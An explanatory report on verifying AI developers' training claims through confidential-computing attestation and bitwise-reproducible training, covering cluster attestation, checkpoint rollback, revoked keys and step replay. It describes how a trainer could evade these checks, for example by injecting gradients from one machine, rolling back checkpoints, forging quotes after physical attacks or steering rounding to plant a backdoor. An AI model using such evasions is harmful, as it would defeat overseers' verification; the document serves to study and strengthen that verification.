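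The prototype uses TDX and one H100. Whoever requests an operation, such as training, supplies a challenge value so that the trainer can't pass off an old quote as a new one. The quote produced after training commits to hashes of the dataset, settings, model architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and finished weights, along with the GPU's report.

The only model they trained from scratch was the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained it on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, which they cut into about 572,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 590 million tokens in total. Training Heron-7B would take about 190,000 times as much computing. They also fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights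 and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Job | Without PAL\*M's measurements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.6 minutes | 401.7 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes |
| Calculating statistics of BookCorpus, data on disk | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes |

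Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds for any job, so it takes up a smaller share of the time when the job spends longer on each record. For GPT-2 it accounts for 5.6% of the total time, and for fine-tuning the reported overhead is at most 2.3%. The headline overhead is less than 11% for common operations, but it was 11.2% for one benchmark test and 11.4% for a chat session with Llama. These percentages are shares of the total time, including the overhead, so they understate how much longer the jobs took, especially when the overhead is large. For example, the reported overhead for the BookCorpus statistics is 42.5%, but the job took 74% longer.

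All these times compare one confidential virtual machine with another, so they leave out the slowdown from confidential computing itself, which seems modest at this scale. In separate experiments in *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 trained less than 4% slower on confidential virtual machines with H100s than on ordinary ones.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches for attacks across all possible exchanges of messages. The simulated attacker controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor. Tamarin confirmed that the protocol never reveals the signing keys and that, if a verifier accepts a quote, the reported output came from running the stated operation on the stated inputs. This is good evidence that the protocol's messages work together as intended. But the check assumes that Intel's module, the quoting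 enclave, the code inside the virtual machine and the connection to the GPU are trustworthy. It also examines only a model of the protocol, so it wouldn't find a bug in the Python code that does the hashing.

### What happens after start-up

Guo and colleagues object to relying on reports made when a job starts, because such a report shows that the right software was in place, but a claim about a model depends on what the software did afterwards. They study federated learning, in which several organizations train on their own data and send only updates to a coordinator, who combines them. A participant could start the approved software, pass the check, and then, in one round of training, skip a step that removes personal information, without changing the report made at the start.

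A training job can produce a signed record of each operation, with hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. An auditor joins the records into a graph by connecting two operations whenever an output of one is an input of the other. If someone altered a file between two operations, the hashes don't match and the connection is missing. If a participant skipped the removal of personal information, the graph has no record of that step leading to the training data. Checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds for simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds.

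The second part of the design deals with leaks. Conventional quotes depend on secrets in the main processor's memory, and researchers have repeatedly shown that other software on the machine can infer them. Guo and colleagues therefore propose an environment, called an exclave, that protects the job from interference but does not try to hide its data. The only secret is the signing key, which is kept in a separate security chip. The exclave would require changes to AMD's firmware, so they emulated it on existing hardware. Training models no larger than GPT-2 was less than 12% slower than on unprotected machines.

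PAL\*M already partly meets the objection, because its quote comes after the operation and includes hashes of the inputs and outputs. Issuing several records during a long job would still help. If Pell's machine crashes halfway, the job has to resume from a checkpoint on a disk that the host controls. With a signed record for each half, the verifier can check that the second half loaded the same checkpoint that the first half saved.

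A record made during the run shows that an operation took place at least once, so Pell could fine-tune the model 20 times and publish only the result it liked best. Someone could also use a malformed data file to exploit a bug and take control of the training program, which could then keep requesting quotes with the approved measurements but false hashes. This is a good reason to keep the measured program small.

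### When the trainer owns the machine

The most serious weakness of these designs is that they don't fully cover physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave all physical attacks on the hardware out of scope. Guo and colleagues exclude advanced ones because of the cost and expertise they require. NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the host and can intercept traffic to the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that it does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, which are difficult and likely to destroy it.

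Those assumptions are reasonable for the product's original purpose. A cloud customer worries mainly about a curious administrator or a hacked hypervisor, and a large provider has little to gain from dismantling its own servers to spy on one customer. But a trainer making claims about a model may own the building, can work on the machine for months without anyone watching, and may have a lot to gain from cheating. Cost also deters it less. Larkfield's 256 H100s would cost about \$7.7 million at \$30,000 each, so a company that can afford them could probably pay for some specialist equipment and staff.

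Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat confidential computing on current hardware. A trainer that obtained a processor's signing key could sign a quote for a training run that never took place, and a verifier who sees only the quote could not detect the forgery.

A quote from hardware that the trainer owns is good evidence that an engineer with only network access didn't cheat, but much weaker evidence that the company didn't. The evidence is stronger if somebody else has custody of the machine. If Pell rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, it can't touch the hardware, so cheating would take the provider's help or a break-in. The verifier should ask the provider to confirm that it owns the processor named in the certificates, because a valid quote can come from any genuine processor, including one in Pell's office. A trainer that insists on using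 its own machines could let an outside auditor seal them before the run and inspect the seals afterwards.

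## Attesting a run across thousands of GPUs

A hardware report covers one machine, but the largest models train on thousands. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. At eight GPUs to a machine, that makes 2,048 machines. For hardware reports to cover a whole run of this size, four things have to hold:

1. Every machine proves which software and firmware it is running, and exchanges training data and gradients only with machines that have done the same.
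2. Nobody can alter data unnoticed on its way between processor and GPU, between GPUs, or between machines.
3. Nobody can replace a saved checkpoint with a different one, or with an older one, without the job detecting it.
4. One combined statement names every machine that took part and accounts for the whole period from the first step to the last.

A single bad machine is enough to break the claim, because the cluster averages the gradients. If $N$ machines each contribute a gradient $g_i$, the update uses

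$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

so a machine that wants to shift the average by $v$ only has to add $Nv$ to its own gradient. One machine in 2,048 could train the model on undeclared data while the other 2,047 follow the declared recipe exactly. Many trainers cap the size of the averaged gradient, which limits the damage at each step, but a patient attacker has hundreds of thousands of steps.

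### Joining 2,048 machines into one group

If every machine checked every other, the cluster would have to verify 2,096,128 pairs. A coordinator that checks each machine once needs only 2,048 checks. No standard protocol covers a whole training cluster, but one could work like this:

1. The trainer and the verifier agree on a policy, which lists the approved disk image, firmware versions, training code and number of machines.
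2. The coordinator, a program that itself runs in an attested machine, sends every other machine a fresh random challenge.
3. Each machine creates a key pair in protected memory. It places a hash of the public key and the challenge in its processor's report, and collects reports from its GPUs and switches.
4. The coordinator compares the reports with the policy. It puts the accepted machines' public keys and the hashes of their reports into a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the membership list.
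5. The machines accept connections only from keys on the list.
6. When the job stops or the list changes, the coordinator signs a statement for the segment of the run that has just ended. It contains the membership root, the first and last step, hashes of the model's state at both ends, the reason for stopping and the hash of the previous statement.

A verifier can then use 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, to check that a given machine was a member. The reports take up more room. An H100 machine has eight GPUs and four switches, and NVIDIA's *Attestation* sets out separate procedures for GPUs and switches. With the processor's quote, that makes 13 reports per machine and 26,624 for the cluster. Even at 100 kilobytes per machine, a full set is only about 205 megabytes.

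The key pair in step 3 prevents a relay attack, in which an unapproved machine forwards the challenge to an approved one and presents the answer as its own. The unapproved machine can copy the report, but it can't open a connection without the matching private key. Relays are harder to prevent among the parts of a single system, where a dishonest host might pair a genuine processor with a report from a GPU somewhere else. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a talk in June on attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. The unsolved problems they named include how to bind separate components together to prevent relays and substitutions, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

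### How far current products protect each link

| Link | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted; up to 8 GPUs, with attested switches | Encrypted for up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted for 72 GPUs |
| Machine to machine, or rack to rack | Left to the trainer's software | Left to the trainer's software, over a slow route | Network encryption available, but outside the rack's protected domain |

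For a training claim, it matters more that nobody can change the data than that nobody can read it, though vendors mostly sell this protection as secrecy. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that the data stays unchanged. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) points out that randomly altering encrypted traffic could still introduce unnoticed errors. Each message between processor and GPU therefore carries a tag computed with a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it.

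For traffic between GPUs, Hopper offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA dropped encryption of the NVLink connections in this mode to improve performance, and relies on attesting the switches instead. This is adequate against a remote attacker, but not against someone who can reach the wiring inside the server.

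Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but the feature arrived later than the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur suggested. The paper described an encrypted eight-GPU mode in August 2025, while the release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025), listed only a single-GPU mode for the B200. A customer later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on version 590 of the driver. A trainer planning an attested run should rely on the release notes rather than the white paper.

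Rubin extends the protected domain from a machine to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. The group for the 16,384-GPU run would have 228 members to attest, one per rack, and far more of the traffic would stay inside a protected domain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reported that the racks have been generally available on Oracle's cloud since 27 October 2026. But renting a rack may not include the confidential mode. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting that mode, but not Oracle.

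NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal in October, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Model developers can use it to run protected jobs on dedicated servers in someone else's data center without a virtual machine, and manage the software themselves. NVIDIA extended support to its Grace Blackwell racks at the same time. This protects a trainer from its cloud provider, but a verifier who suspects the trainer benefits only if the attestation reports measure the trainer's software and the verifier can see them.

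### Between machines

Large clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads from and writes to the GPU's memory without involving the processor. Confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell system tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, so data must go from the GPU to its own machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the other GPU.

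The encrypted route between GPU and processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second, because the current software uses only one processor core per GPU for encryption. A 400-gigabit network card, common in large clusters, carries 50 gigabytes per second. Each GPU would therefore get about a fifth of its normal network speed, and the program in the virtual machine would still have to encrypt the data again before sending it to another machine.

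A standard called TDISP is meant to remove this detour. It lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device such as a GPU or a network card into its protected area, with the hardware handling encryption. Blackwell GPUs support TDISP, but the processor and any switch between it and the GPU must support it too. For RDMA, the network card must as well. In June 2026, the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for the benchmarked system.

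Tech Edition reported that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic on Vera Rubin racks at up to 800 gigabits per second. This would protect data between racks at full network speed. But if the network cards do the encryption, they handle unencrypted data, so the cards also need to be attested, and the connection between each GPU and its card needs protection.

### The measured slowdown

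Published figures for training cover one machine. The same benchmark compared eight B200s with confidential mode on and off:

| Model | Time per step, off | Time per step, on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

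(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.) All of the increase came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the calculations ran at full speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a budget of \$100 million for a run the size of Llama 3's, so a slowdown of 10% to 13% would add about \$10 million to \$13 million.

NVIDIA's advertised figure of up to 98% of normal performance is for inference. The company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput drops of 1.0% to 7.5%.

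No one appears to have published a measurement of confidential training across several machines, but a rough calculation shows how much the slowdown could vary. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of computing, network transfers happen in the background, and confidential mode cuts their speed to a fifth. If the transfers normally take 1 second, they now take 5, and the step is no slower. If they normally take 6 seconds, they now take 30, and the step takes at least three times as long. A trainer could rearrange the work so that less data crosses the network, but a slowdown of that size would rule out confidential mode for most large runs.

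### Restarts and changing membership

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 records 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, or about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change settings or datasets. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs accounted for 148 and faulty GPU memory for another 72.

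If each hardware problem took a machine out of the job, the set of machines changed about 327 times, or six times a day. This is only an estimate, because the record doesn't include the number of replacements. The job could have restarted on the same machines after most of the remaining 139 stops.

A cautious operator would attest the whole cluster again after each stop, producing 466 sets of 26,624 reports, or 12.4 million in total. Attesting only the machines that had joined, rebooted or reset a GPU would need fewer reports. These events are easy to define because resetting a GPU or shutting down a confidential virtual machine destroys its encryption keys. If the training program crashes but the virtual machine keeps running, the old reports still apply, provided the measured software controls how the program restarts.

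The benchmark left out the time needed for attestation and for starting confidential virtual machines. If these took two minutes at each stop, they would add about 15.5 hours over the 54 days, or 1.2%. The number of stops also grows with the size of the cluster. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, a job using 100,000 GPUs would stop about 53 times a day.

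Confidential mode also makes faults harder to diagnose. It disables the counters and profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a GPU is slow, because an attacker could use them to learn about the data. NVIDIA has a development mode that keeps the encryption and restores the counters, but the verifier must decide in advance whether to accept machines in that mode.

Gaps in the evidence show up when a verifier lines up the segment statements. This is an invented example:

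| Segment | Steps | Machines with valid reports | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 80,001–80,900 | 2,048 of 2,048 | Matches the end of segment 210 |
| 212 | 80,801–81,650 | 2,047 of 2,048 | Matches the checkpoint from step 80,800 |
| 213 | 81,701–82,500 | 2,048 of 2,048 | Matches nothing on record |

The overlap between segments 211 and 212 is harmless because the job crashed at step 80,900 and resumed from a checkpoint saved 100 steps earlier. But a replacement machine then joined without a valid report and could have sent arbitrary gradients for 850 steps. Between segments 212 and 213, evidence is missing for the entire cluster. The step numbers suggest that 50 steps took place, but the reports don't rule out 5,000.

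Gaps like these can have innocent causes. The attestation service may be down when a machine needs to rejoin, and leaving 16,384 GPUs idle costs about \$33,000 an hour at an assumed \$2 per GPU-hour. An engineer may well let the machine in and plan to get its report later. The software should reject machines without valid reports, and the trainer should keep spare machines attested and ready.

### Checkpoints on outside storage

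A checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 4.9 terabytes if it stores the weights and Adam's two running averages as 32-bit numbers. It usually goes to shared storage that administrators control. To make a swap detectable, each machine hashes its part of the checkpoint before writing it, and the coordinator puts the Merkle root of these hashes in the segment statement. On restart, the machines hash what they load and check the hashes against that root. Each of the 2,048 machines hashes about 2.4 gigabytes, which takes a few seconds. The check needs no secret key, unless the trainer also wants to hide the weights from the storage provider.

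Rollback is harder to detect, because an old checkpoint is genuine and has a valid hash. Suppose somebody shuts down every machine at step 40,000 and restarts the job from the checkpoint at step 30,000. The shutdown erases the machines' protected memory, so the cluster has no record of the later steps. The trainer could try several versions of those 10,000 steps and keep the one it preferred. It could also start two clusters from the same checkpoint, both with valid reports, and show the verifier only one of them.

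The cluster therefore needs a record of its checkpoints that the trainer doesn't control, and a witnessed transparency log can provide it. The coordinator registers each new checkpoint's root in the log. Before a restart, it fetches the latest tree head, checks that it has valid witness signatures and a fresh timestamp, and loads only the newest registered checkpoint. If engineers have a good reason to load an older one, the coordinator first registers the rollback. The same rule exposes a second cluster, which would also have to register its restart in that log.

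The record of the training data also has to survive restarts. The multiset hash in PAL\*M, the single-machine design described earlier, extends easily to a cluster, with each machine hashing the records it reads and the coordinator multiplying the results. After a crash, the machines reread some records, so the product would no longer match the dataset. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to include the product so far, and the machines have to return to that value when they reload the checkpoint.

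### Firmware updates and revoked keys

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. That is reasonable for a short job, but in a run that lasts several months, a report from day 1 is poor evidence about day 60. Attesting all 2,048 machines once a day for 60 days would take 122,880 machine checks, which is small compared with the 12.4 million reports under the cautious restart policy.

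Firmware will probably change during such a run. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper systems has a bug that can make a GPU disappear during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, and recommends version 1.7.0. It also warns that systems on version 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Such restrictions help keep attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, but they also make it hard for a trainer to undo an update after finding a problem with it.

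Each update changes the measurements in the reports, so the policy has to allow for it. The verifier could approve the new version's values before the update starts. The segment statements should record which machines ran which version, because the cluster will run mixed versions for a while if trainers update a few machines at a time. If the update fixed a security flaw, the verifier also has to decide how far to trust the part of the run from the weeks before it, when somebody might have exploited the flaw.

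Revoking a key also casts doubt on earlier reports. Suppose NVIDIA revokes one GPU's certificate on day 40 because somebody has extracted its key. The trainer can remove that machine and carry on, but whoever had the key could also have signed false reports before day 40, and the verifier may not know when the theft happened. Registering every report in a transparency log as it is made prevents a forger from later adding a report for day 10, but a thief who already had the key by then could have registered a false report that day.

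If the revoked certificate covers a whole batch of chips, thousands of GPUs could lose their attested status at once. The trainer and verifier should agree beforehand whether the trainer will then stop the run or continue with a known gap in the attestation. A job that checks for revocations only at start-up would keep running, and nobody would notice the revocation until the next restart.

### Trust in a few chip vendors

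Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to relying on hardware reports for international agreements. A handful of companies own the hardware designs, and the researchers argue that countries can't base an agreement on a single firm's supply chain. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install across clusters. Open hardware designs would reduce dependence on vendors but take even longer, because countries would first have to agree on a design.

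Supporters of confidential computing answer that usable hardware is already installed. Three generations of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a confidential mode, and the estimate of six to ten years applies to new chips. That answers the objection about time, but the evidence still depends on one or two vendors. The reports from an H100 or B200 machine lead back to certificates from NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, and in a Vera Rubin rack NVIDIA makes the processors as well as the GPUs. Attesting more machines doesn't make the evidence more independent. Even where there are two vendors, they don't check each other. Someone who can forge the processor's quote can invent an entire virtual machine, and someone who can forge a GPU's report can connect a fake GPU to a real virtual machine.

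Some major AI developers also train on chips that lack confidential computing. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support it. Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. In a run on chips without this feature, the CPUs could attest to the software they loaded, but the chips doing most of the arithmetic could not.

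In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use network cards with signed firmware on existing clusters until auditors have their own devices, and they consider using protected execution on GPUs to cover traffic inside a machine. They object to making such hardware the permanent basis of a treaty.

No developer appears to have published end-to-end hardware evidence for a large training run. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical means existed for checking trainers' claims about their runs. The racks that have gone on sale since then could make a first attempt easier, because a small enough run can stay inside the protected domain. Heron-7B, the fictional model from the example statement, needs $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If each GPU ran at the 550 trillion operations per second that a B200 reached in confidential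 mode, a 72-GPU rack would train Heron-7B in about 25 days and the largest Llama 3 model in about 30 years. Rubin GPUs should be faster.

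## Making each training step repeatable bit for bit

A verifier who can recompute a training step doesn't have to trust the machine that ran it first. The verifier loads the state the trainer saved before the step, runs the declared batch through the declared code, hashes the new state and compares the result with the hash in the trainer's log. The comparison works only if two honest parties get exactly the same bits. If they do, the verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, so changes caused by a few poisoned examples can't pass as rounding error.

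### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine and software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as an H100 and a laptop. Donaghy and colleagues point out that people often confuse the two, and that the "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning frameworks provides only determinism.

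Without deterministic mode, results can vary from run to run even on one GPU. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. The largest deviation in any gradient averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049 without deterministic mode, depending on the type of attention, and zero with it.

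*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a popular training framework, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. A driver update can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads. A trainer who wants to support replay therefore has to record driver versions as well as the training code.

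### Causes of difference and their cures

Donaghy and colleagues ran into all of the following problems when they trained Open-1B, the small language model whose training steps anyone can replay. Most of the fixes are in RepOps, a library of arithmetic operations from their company, Gensyn.

| Why the bits differ | Cure |
|---|---|
| GPUs add the terms of a sum in different orders | Fix one order for all hardware |
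| Some programs round once when computing $a \times b + c$, others twice | Always round twice |
| Some chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero | Make every chip do so |
| Chips generate different random numbers from the same seed | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position |
| The order of the data depends on the number of GPUs | Fix the order before dividing the data among GPUs |
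| The order in which GPUs combine their gradients depends on the cluster | Fix that order too |
| Some chips divide by $n$, others multiply by a rounded $1/n$ | Always multiply by the same rounded $1/n$ |

Summation matters most. Fixing its order doesn't mean giving up parallel computing, because a matrix multiplication consists of many separate sums:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\, b_{kj}.$$

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, which lets a GPU compute different entries $c_{ij}$ in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in the order $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. A fixed order can also be a balanced tree, in which the program adds the terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 terms, this takes 10 rounds of parallel additions instead of 1,023 additions in a row. Yang and colleagues built such a tree into a GPU compiler, and 19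 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their speed with no restriction on the order.

The result of $a \times b + c$ can depend on whether the program rounds the product before adding. With three significant decimal digits, $1.23 \times 4.56 = 5.6088$ rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A "fused multiply-add" instruction rounds only at the end and gives 0.0088. The fused answer is more accurate, but compilers use the instruction only on some hardware, so RepOps turns it off. RepOps also gives up some accuracy for numbers very close to zero. Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, so RepOps makes every other processor do the same.

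Ordinary data loaders distribute data differently when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues defined a single sequence of text windows $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, each 4,097 tokens long, that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. In a run with $R$ GPUs numbered from 0, GPU $r$ takes window $W_m$ if $m \bmod R = r$. Each step uses the same windows even if GPUs are added, although different GPUs may load them.

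Combining gradients needed new software. NVIDIA's NCCL library chooses an order of addition that depends on the layout of the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, they matched NCCL's result to about one part in $10^{11}$, which is still useless for comparing hashes. In their replacement, the eight GPUs in each machine add their gradients in a fixed order, and the six machines then combine their totals $g_1$ to $g_6$ as

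$$\bigl((g_1 \oplus g_2) \oplus (g_3 \oplus g_4)\bigr) \oplus (g_5 \oplus g_6),$$

where $\oplus$ is addition followed by rounding. One computer can follow the same order by working out the gradients in turn.

### What determinism costs on fixed hardware

Some developers of large models already make training deterministic, for reasons unrelated to outside verification. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model family whose largest model has 1.6 trillion weights. If the loss suddenly jumps, determinism lets engineers rerun the same calculation to find out whether the hardware, the software or the model design caused it.

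DeepSeek's main problem was that the processing units in a GPU add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's kernels instead give each unit its own buffer, then add up the buffers in a fixed order. They do something similar when several GPUs send results to the same place in another GPU's memory. The kernels are also "batch-invariant", meaning the result for a token doesn't depend on its position in the batch. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall percentage.

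Attention is the part of a training step that slows down most when made repeatable. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, start from FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention. Its deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, but only in the backward pass, which calculates gradients. The processing units have to add their results in a fixed order, so many sit idle until their turn.

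Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by reordering the work. Suppose four units must each add to the same four blocks of the gradient. If all of them start with block 1, three have to wait. If each starts with a different block and then moves to the next, no two units need the same block at once. Schedules based on this and related ideas made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if that speed-up applied where throughput had fallen most, throughput would still be about 20% below that of the nondeterministic version. Across a whole layer of a model, including the parts that aren't attention, the average gain was about 5%.

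Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much determinism slows complete training steps, using a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. It added 1.6% to the time per step with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The slowdown grows with passage length because attention takes up more of the work.

Those figures don't cover models whose layers are split among several GPUs, which must add up partial results within every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found two NCCL settings that make this addition deterministic, but they reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% and 89%. They estimate that the better setting could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, though much of the delay might overlap with computation. They propose writing a faster replacement.

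### Rounding logs

An auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the trainer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to match results across GPU types without rewriting the arithmetic. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the output to 32 bits. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the digits that the rounding removes.

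Occasionally the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer ends up with 2 and the auditor with 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down" and the auditor rounds down too. But copying every direction would create new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both should end up with 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the value is far enough from the rounded result, and otherwise logs "ignore".

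This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million weights) and for fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main drawback is the size of the logs. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens but produced 18 to 20 megabytes of compressed log, of which the auditor needed only about 20 entries. At that rate, the 4-million-token batch in the Heron-7B example would produce about 156 gigabytes per step, and Heron-7B's larger layers would add more.

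The trainer also gains a little freedom to cheat. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values where the auditor will follow its log and choose which way to round them. Twenty such choices allow about a million versions of a step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every version still comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Separately, Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

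### Open-1B

RepOps avoids logs by making the arithmetic identical on every machine. The 2025 version worked on one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit precision. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an A100 took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch at the same precision, and on the older T4 it took 374% longer.

Donaghy and colleagues extended the approach to a cluster for Open-1B, which Gensyn released in 2026. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. Engineering problems interrupted it several times, and each time the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, so they could check that the hashes matched those from before the interruption.

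They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the training code and a hash for every step. The hash covers the batch, gradients, weights and optimizer state. To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. In the main part of the run, it processes six small batches for each GPU, adds the gradients in the cluster's order, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The audit software runs on consumer NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. To check step 40,050, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 40,000 and replay 50 steps, or get the state from somebody who has already done so.

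The run was slow. This table compares its software with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model, with hashing turned off in both:

| Machines (8 H100s each) | PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B, tokens per second | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

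The gap narrows partly because the slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch more. Hashing added about 6 seconds to each step, which reduced Open-1B's speed on six machines to 169,400 tokens per second and widened the gap to 6.7 times. Most of this delay may be avoidable, since the team hashed on the machines' CPUs and plans to move the work to the GPUs. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days.

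The table also understates how much slower RepOps is than PyTorch, because Open-1B did most of its matrix multiplications on 8-bit integers while the PyTorch version used the 16-bit BF16 format. With BF16 in both, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one machine. Adding integers also involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that this would make verification easier, but that no frontier model uses 8-bit integers throughout pretraining.

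Open-1B is also weaker than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, with an average benchmark score of 25.4 against 31.9. OLMo had the advantage of ten times as many training tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues say they used fewer partly because their software was slow. The 8-bit arithmetic probably lowered the model's quality too. When they trained the same design on the same data with ordinary PyTorch in BF16, the final loss was about 0.2 lower, so the model gave the correct next token roughly 20% more probability on average.

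Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B "fully auditable", which is a claim about what outsiders can do. Their paper gives no figure for how many steps outsiders have replayed, and there seems to be no public count. The evidence so far therefore comes mostly from the team's own tests.

Their paper also describes RepOps as "proprietary". This matters because the library defines the correct answer for every operation, so an auditor who can't read and rebuild it has to trust the trainer's own software when checking the trainer. It would be a big improvement if somebody else wrote a second implementation from a published specification of the order and rounding of every operation.

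### Settling a dispute with Verde

Arun and colleagues designed a procedure called Verde for use with RepOps. If an auditor's hash differs from the trainer's, Verde lets a referee determine which of them is wrong with very little computing.

Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same job of 85,000 steps, and they return different weights. Both started from the same state, so a referee could look for the first step at which their states differed. The referee could start by asking each company for a hash of its state after step 42,500. If the hashes match, the states diverged later; otherwise, they diverged at or before that step. Each such question halves the range, so 17 are enough to find the step, since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ exceeds 85,000.

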